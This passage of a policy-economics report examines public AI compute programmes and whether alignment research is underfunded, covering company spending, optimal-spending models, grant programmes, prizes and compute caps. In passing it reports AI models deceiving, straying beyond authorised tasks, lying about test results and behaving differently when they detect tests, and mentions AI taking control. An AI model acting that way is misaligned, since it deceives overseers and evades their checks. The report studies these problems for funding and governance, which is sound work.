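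| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 chips of several types in private data centres | About ₹65 ($0.75) an hour after subsidy | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Indian AI models and start-ups |

JUPITER also runs climate and physics simulations, so AI projects get only part of its time.

Competitiveness is a major aim of all three foreign programmes. European officials want start-ups that can challenge American ones, and both Britain and India speak of "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that doesn't depend on foreign companies. In India this aim partly coincides with a neglected need. The government allotted Sarvam AI, a start-up training models in Indian languages, 4,096 H100s, three times the total number of H100-class chips on Dahan's list. Speakers of smaller Indian languages could benefit, though foreign companies already serve Hindi fairly well.

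Unlike the others, India makes users pay something. The charge discourages people from asking for computing time they won't use, but it also favours start-ups with investors over university groups with no grant.

### The gap with frontier companies

The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is roughly 60 times the power of JUPITER, which draws about 16 megawatts at full load. The American pilot's H100-class chips would need about two megawatts, or about one five-hundredth of Colossus 2's power. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the gap in computing is larger than the gap in power.

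*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. The compute used to train such models has been doubling about every five months.

Governments also buy slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, if a government takes three years to plan and build a machine, the computing power sold each quarter will have grown about 16-fold by the time it opens. No realistic public budget can keep up with that growth, so it is more useful to ask what neglected applications need.

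### What JUPITER could do in a month

An H100-class chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. JUPITER is the largest machine in the four programmes, and if one project had all of it for 30 days, it could perform:

24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Some American government supercomputers, such as Aurora in Illinois, have more chips, but using one of them would not change the results much. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) per token of text. The table uses that rule for the second and third jobs and Meta's own figure for the first.

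| Job | Operations | Time on all of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| Train Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 46 days |
| Train Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA with 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Under 3 days |
| Adapt a model with 70 billion parameters to a billion tokens of farm advice | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 44 seconds |

Eight chips could finish the farm job in about a day and a half, so it doesn't need a supercomputer. At $3 per chip-hour, one run would cost less than $1,000. A team would repeat the job many times while testing different data, but even 50 runs would cost less than $50,000.

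Running a model for many users takes more computing power. Suppose 100 million farmers each ask one question a week, the average answer is 500 tokens long, and each chip produces 500 tokens a second. About 165 chips running all year could answer them for roughly $4 million, or four cents per farmer. The service would need spare chips for busy hours, but the JUPITER supercomputer could produce 12 years' worth of these answers in a month.

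Few neglected applications need a machine of JUPITER's size. A large scientific model such as Evo 2 does, at least for a few days. Checking published research could also use a lot of computing. At $25 per study, the most Holtdirk and colleagues spent, checking all three million papers published each year would cost $75 million. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for about six weeks of JUPITER. But most papers don't come with data that a computer could reanalyse, so the practical need is much smaller. The main reason to occupy a whole national machine for months is to train a general-purpose model, which is what companies already spend the most on.

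### Reserving time for neglected work

Public machines are already full, so any time a well-funded field uses is unavailable to other projects. A government that gives the time to whoever would pay most will support much the same work as the market. Reserving some of it for projects with large social value and no likely buyer makes more sense. Time on a machine is also easier to monitor than cash, because the operator can see who used it and for how long.

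Another argument for public compute is independence, since researchers who rely on a company's free computing may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warns that AI resources are consolidating in a few companies and calls for public programmes to spread access to them. Independence is a good reason to have some public capacity, including for alignment research, but it requires far less computing than a frontier company has.

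INCITE, which awards time on the US Energy Department's largest supercomputers, sets aside 10% of that time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reports that 14 such projects won awards, in a round where 143 proposals requested more than 141 million node-hours. (A node is one of the linked computers in a supercomputer.) A public programme could reserve a similar share for neglected applications. Applicants would explain why no company is likely to do the work and name a clinic, ministry or journal that has agreed to try the result.

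### Why free computing may not be enough

Data are often scarcer than chips. Researchers who answered an early NSF survey on NAIRR complained that datasets were missing, cleaning data was laborious, and sensitive records were difficult to use. Antypas called access to trusted data a central challenge. Cheap computing is little help to researchers who lack recordings of a language or results from testing molecules on a microbe. India's monsoon programme had free AI models but still needed money for testing, local adaptation and delivery.

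Research groups also need staff with computing experience. Dahan lists failure to show experience with computing on a similar scale as a common weakness of proposals. Expecting this experience protects expensive machines from people who can't use them, but it favours laboratories that already have computers. NAIRR partly solves the problem with small start-up awards, which applicants can get within two weeks. Some researchers also don't know what is available, according to Government Technology.

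Owning the machines isn't clearly cheaper than renting them. Atkins and colleagues describe a $50 million, five-year partnership in Utah for a supercomputer with 264 Nvidia H200s, a faster version of the H100. If the $50 million covers every cost and the chips never sit idle, each chip-hour costs $4.32. Specialised cloud companies rented out the same chip for less in 2025. But the Utah price also includes storage, training and support staff, and universities with confidential medical records may need a machine they control.

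Committees may also choose badly. Reviewers can tell whether a proposal is technically sound but are less able to predict whether a ministry will use the result, and a reserve for "beneficial" projects would invite applicants to exaggerate. Studying the results of past decisions would help. For fiscal year 2026, NSF planned to study one topic area, looking at either the pilot's lessons or its early outcomes there. A better study would compare projects that narrowly won computing time with those that narrowly missed it, and count how many in each group produced something people still used three years later.

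### Credits for commercial models

Governments could instead buy credits for commercial AI models and give those to researchers and public services. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, present a successful style of request from a public data portal with about a million users a month. The portal wanted to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its monthly estimate was:

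- Text sent to the model: 50 million tokens at $5 per million = $250
- Text produced by the model: 75 million tokens at $15 per million = $1,125

That comes to $1,375 a month, or $16,500 a year. The request, which the presenters rated "excellent", gave the monthly figure as $1,335 and asked for $16,000. The budget allows only 75 tokens of output per user each month, or about 55 words, so either the answers would be very short or most visitors would not use the model. Even ten times as much text would cost $165,000 a year, far less than a supercomputer.

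Credits give a small organisation access to the best models without any hardware to maintain, and the organisation can switch if a better or cheaper model appears. They suit a charity that answers farmers' questions or a team that checks papers, but they are a poor choice for researchers who need to examine a model's inner workings, or who need the same model in five years so that others can repeat the experiment. Confidential data may also have to stay off a company's servers.

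It matters who chooses the projects. In 2025 Microsoft offered NAIRR researchers up to $3.5 million of cloud credits for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025). All three fields have large commercial markets. If the government buys the credits, it can direct them to other fields. It can also let applicants choose among suppliers, whose competition should keep the price down.

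If research credits covered the data portal's first 12 months, someone would still have to find another $16,500 for each year after that, because users would go on asking questions. For a service like this, a small, renewable operating grant would be more useful than a large allocation on a supercomputer. The grant should let the organisation spend the money on translators, agronomists or data collection if those are scarcer than computing.

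## Whether alignment research is underserved

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Companies usually can't sell it directly, but some of it improves products that customers already pay for. The rest mainly protects people who may never deal with the company, or helps developers of future models.

### Who benefits from alignment work

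A business that pays for a coding agent wants it to follow instructions, leave unrelated files alone and admit when a test fails. If it doesn't, customers notice within days, and many can switch to a rival. Fixing such faults raises the margin m, so a company has as much reason to work on them as on speed or price. Customers have much less reason to pay for other kinds of alignment work:

| Work | Example | Main beneficiaries | Can a developer charge for it? |
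|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reliability | Keeping an agent within its assigned task | Customers | Yes |
| Rare catastrophic failures | Estimating the odds of a failure that tests have never produced | The public | Very little |
| Future systems | Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors | Later developers and the public | Not yet |
| General methods | A published technique for detecting deception | All developers | Only until rivals copy it |

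Rare failures can do great harm in total even if hardly any customer sees one. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in ten million tasks. A customer who gives it 100,000 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of seeing it that year. If all customers together give it ten billion tasks a year, it happens about 1,000 times.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda of the American philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, includes the questions of how to estimate the odds of failures that may never appear in a finite set of tests and how people can supervise systems whose work they can't judge.

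Alignment work on today's products overlaps with work on later models. A method that catches today's coding agents lying about test results may also work on later models, so the public would get it as a spillover from ordinary product development. The more often that happens, the weaker the case for outside funding. Schmidt Sciences doubts that methods will carry over this way, because current ones often improve a model's behaviour only in situations like those in its training.

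### What misbehaviour costs a company

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

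OpenAI gave up sales of a model it had already paid to train, so it must have expected that releasing the model would hurt the company more than losing those sales. But customers would notice the reported faults themselves. The decision is therefore good evidence that companies work on everyday reliability, and weaker evidence that they work on failures customers never see.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by customer demand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Recently released models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so the delay could be expensive. It may also do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, since smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.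 Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, estimated a median postponement of only two to three days.

Rival companies also publish alignment research together. In December 2026, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and two safety organisations released *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues), a mathematical account of why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. The next day, Kaplan (2026) responded to data from OpenAI by publishing similar figures, which companies rarely share, on how well Anthropic's models predict text (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

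An accident at one AI company could bring lawsuits and strict rules for the whole industry, so rivals have a common interest in preventing one. Sharing alignment research also saves them from repeating each other's work. But a company that can use its rivals' results for free has less reason to pay for its own research.

### Why companies may still do too little

If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the developer may lose contracts, but the patients suffer most of the harm. This is an externality, so the developer will spend too little on preventing such shutdowns.

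Competition makes caution more expensive. Suppose two companies are each considering waiting a month to do extra safety work. If both wait, each saves $1 billion in expected damage to its own business and loses only $500 million in sales, because customers have nowhere else to go. A company that waits alone loses $2 billion in sales to its rival. Each company would wait if it could be sure that the other would too, but without that assurance, neither does.

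Anthropic has described its own position similarly. Tom's Hardware reports that it would pause development only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. Many people inside these companies evidently don't expect the companies to pace development on their own.

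Buyers also can't see much of what they would be paying for. One company might spend $1 billion preventing rare disasters and another nothing, yet their models could get the same scores on every public test. Some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Careful companies therefore have trouble charging more than careless ones.

Public promises haven't solved this. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible the following year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

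### How much companies and funders spend

In 2025 IFP put safety research at around 2% of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year, but it didn't explain how it arrived at either figure. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, had earlier found the same 2% share in its count of papers from 2017 to 2022. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety.

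The best figure from inside a company comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which estimated that safety research used about 6% of the computing power the company devoted to AI research and development during one week in July. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains what the company left out.

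| Measure | Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | About 2% | 2025 | Technical research on AI misuse and misalignment, as a share of AI papers |
| Money | About $100 million a year | 2025 | Funding for the same research |
| People | About 600 | 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers |
| Anthropic's computing | About 6% | July 13–20, 2026 | Safety research, leaving out work that also makes models more capable and the classifiers that screen for misuse |

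A small share of a frontier company's computing budget can be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) puts paying customers' share of Anthropic's computing costs at 27–38% at most. If half of the computing goes to research, 6% of that half costs $1.2 billion a year. That excludes salaries and is still 12 times IFP's estimate for the whole field in 2025.

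Spending may not have grown 12-fold. IFP's estimate probably left out most of the work inside companies, and one week may not represent a year. Anthropic may also be unusual. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post meant to count companies' safety publications, describes a common belief among safety researchers that Anthropic devotes more of its resources to safety than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does. On that view, Meta and the Chinese developers do even less.

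### Jones's calculation of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

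How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's main case makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The lives of future generations count for nothing.

If the country spends a fraction s of GDP each year for ten years, the remaining risk is:

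risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(10s)

Jones calculated that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
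| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These results seem too high by Jones's own valuation of a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income. Jones converts the value of a life into years of consumption at $56,000 a year, which puts the cost at about $88,000. The spending lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely reason is that the March 2025 version of the model counts only one year of lost consumption against the benefit, although people pay for ten.

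Counting all ten years changes the main result. The first dollar then buys only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best level of spending at a 1% risk is zero. But the answer depends heavily on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the best level of spending in the corrected model is about 8% of income a year.

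Jones also gives a rougher calculation, which assumes that raising spending by 1% cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Small budgets achieve much more under this assumption. The calculation gives 1.8% of GDP in the paper and about 0.18% after the same correction, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States. That would still be far more than anyone spends on alignment research.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even stronger conclusion, calling underinvestment in alignment research "colossal". They calculate that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk. But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk entirely, so it measures the value of safety without estimating how far research could reduce the risk.

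### Why a small share doesn't prove neglect

Some readers have concluded from Jones's figures that safety work gets less than a thousandth of the funding it should. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts the right amount for the United States at $290 billion a year or more ("OOMs" are factors of ten). Shared among McAleese's 600 researchers, that would be over $480 million each, which they couldn't use well. Jones's estimate also covers all ways of reducing the risk, not only safety research. His comparison with COVID-19 counts lost economic activity as spending, so any activity lost by slowing AI development would count too.

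A share of the total also can't show what the next dollar would achieve. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, while a researcher studying why a model lies may need mostly time and access to the model. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that its 6% doesn't measure its whole effort, since safety research generally needs less computing power.

Proposed targets have the same weakness. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and colleagues called in 2024 for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes 25% of computing, partly because safety often takes up 20–30% of the capital cost of a nuclear plant. But nobody knows what spending a quarter of an AI company's computing on safety would achieve, whereas engineers know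 fairly well what a reactor's containment building does.

Gan models how extra computing for safety research might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, an AI company starts with 5% of its computing in safety research. Doubling that share speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns. But moving more computing from customers to safety research, and using it early, cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of AI services.

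On Gan's assumptions, the extra safety work therefore removes about half of the hazard for the price of two months of AI services. Jones assumes that removing a quarter of the risk takes a full year of national income. Neither measured how effective safety research is. Gan relied on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Jones chose a round number and varied it. The case for more spending depends mostly on which assumption is closer to the truth.

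### Whether AI speeds up alignment research less

AI could widen any gap between alignment and other AI research. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI helps capability research (work that makes models more powerful) more than alignment research, the balance will shift toward capabilities even if budgets stay the same.

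There is good reason to expect that, because improvements in capability are easier to check than improvements in alignment. An agent can try hundreds of changes to a training method and keep the ones that help a model predict text better. Kaplan notes that researchers can use this measure, called pretraining loss, to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of its training. Alignment researchers have no single number like that. A model that passes a test for honesty may be honest, or it may have recognised the test. An agent told to improve the score could make the model better at passing the test without making it more honest.

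But researchers can check some alignment work quickly. They can train a model to have a hidden fault and then see which methods find it, much as DARPA planted flaws in real software. AI agents can run many such tests overnight. Some capability research also takes a long time to check, such as a training run that lasts months.

Accounts of Anthropic's figures disagree about what one number, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, safety accounted for about 12% of the computing in AI-led research, twice its share of all research computing. That would suggest AI agents help safety researchers at least as much as their colleagues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12% as the share of all research computing that AI agents used, which would not show how much of their work was on safety. Under either reading, the figure does not measure what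 the research achieved.

Even with AI's help, people remain the bottleneck in some of this work. An automated system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of its agents' activity each week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. AI will probably speed up alignment research most where a test that is hard to cheat on already exists. Such tests are a good use of outside funding, since every developer could use them and none could easily charge for them.

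### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical staff, launched the Alignment Project, the largest public attempt to fill the gap. This push funding started with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Amazon also offered up to £5 million of cloud credits, and private investors offered venture capital for commercial ideas, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

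OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the first projects:

| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries | More than 800 |
| Shortlist for full proposals | 101 |
| Grants | 60 |

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average.

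A low success rate doesn't prove that money was short, since many of the rejected proposals may have been poor. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* offers better evidence. It says the company's £5.6 million would increase the number of high-quality projects, already vetted by the programme, that could be funded in that round. The programme therefore had good proposals it couldn't otherwise afford, which is close to a direct test of what additional funding would achieve.

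OpenAI also says companies are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power. It suggests that outsiders explore theory and ideas that don't fit any company's plans, including ones that would matter if today's methods stop working. This fits the division by beneficiary well, because companies have the least commercial reason to do this exploratory work.

The projects partly follow that plan. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. A third project, led by the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, aims to make AI training more predictable. It will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance,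 improvements a company might pay for. UK AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the quality of the team. It could also consider whether a company would do the work anyway.

If several rival companies donate to a common fund, each pays a small part of the cost and can use all of the results. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the choice of projects, which reduces the risk that donors steer researchers away from awkward questions. But the amounts are tiny. The £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about eight hours.

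The funding may be too irregular to build careers on. When UK AISI announced the grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An economist can spend a year on an alignment problem and then go back to economics, but a new researcher who wants to specialise in alignment needs to know that there will be money in three years.

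### Alignment prizes and purchase commitments

Past prizes for alignment work have been small, and most rewarded ideas or tests. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even when a false answer would look better to the people evaluating it. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The judges found a failure case for every proposal, so the money went to promising ideas rather than a solution.

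The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and no larger prizes. Google researchers then found that performance on six of the 11 tasks improved again with a still larger model. The Center for AI Safety later offered $250,000 for new safety tests, in prizes of $20,000 and $50,000.

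These contests were a cheap way to get ideas from people outside the field. They are poor evidence of what a $100 million prize would do, because nobody has tried one. The main difficulty would be defining success. A funder could plant hidden faults in models and pay for tools that find them, but those tools might still miss faults that arise by accident.

Proposals to buy alignment research in advance are at an early stage. In 2024 a reader commenting on Pinsent (2024), in *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentioned that a group was thinking about such a commitment for "AI safety credits", but didn't say what a credit would be. A credit would need a measurable unit, like a ton of carbon dioxide or a dose of vaccine, and there is no such unit for alignment.

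A purchase commitment could work better for tools that developers would use repeatedly. For example, governments could promise to pay for 200 inspections of new models with any tool that finds 90% of planted faults and raises few false alarms. The promise would prevent a hold-up problem, in which buyers force down the price after the tool has been built. This problem is likely when only a handful of companies build frontier models. A grant is a better choice for a new theory of how models form goals.

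### Making developers bear the cost

Grants and prizes use other people's money to make up for the harm that companies ignore. Governments can instead make the companies pay for that harm, which gives them a financial reason to prevent it.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm, because courts can make them pay for it. It works best for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, and works badly for disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $15 billion on removing the danger, even though this would prevent $200 billion of expected damage. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed larger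 penalties in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, so that companies pay before a disaster happens.

Audits help with the competition problem because they let a company prove it is keeping a promise. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls computing one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Such an audit can show that a company gave 10% of its computing to safety research, but not that the research was good.

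Regulators could use verified reports to limit how companies use their computing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with an example company:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |

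They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the time to agree on more lasting rules.

A cap on capability research would give companies a reason to relabel it as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) recommend counting doubtful cases as capability research. That makes relabelling harder, but it penalises safety work that also makes models more useful, which is some of the work companies are most willing to fund.

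The extra computing for safety also has to be diverted from other uses. In Gan's model, taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models. Gan concludes that a company like Anthropic should take it from capability research, because so little of its computing serves customers. That conclusion depends on the lower estimate of the customers' share, and the higher estimate could favor taking it from customers instead.

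Laws in several American states already require companies to publicly describe their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports these laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, slightly more than the rough estimate of what Anthropic spends on computing for safety research. But if the company expects only a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine, its expected cost is $150 million.

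A rule that makes further AI development depend on progress in safety could create much more demand for alignment research. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models, based partly on pretraining loss. A company wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Alignment research would then be worth as much to the company as its next model, and nobody outside the company would have to choose which research to fund.

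A limit based only on pretraining loss would be weak, because a company could stay within it while using reinforcement learning to make its models more capable. Somebody also has to decide what counts as understanding a model well enough. A company that loses money every week it waits will prefer an easy test, so outsiders should write and run the test.
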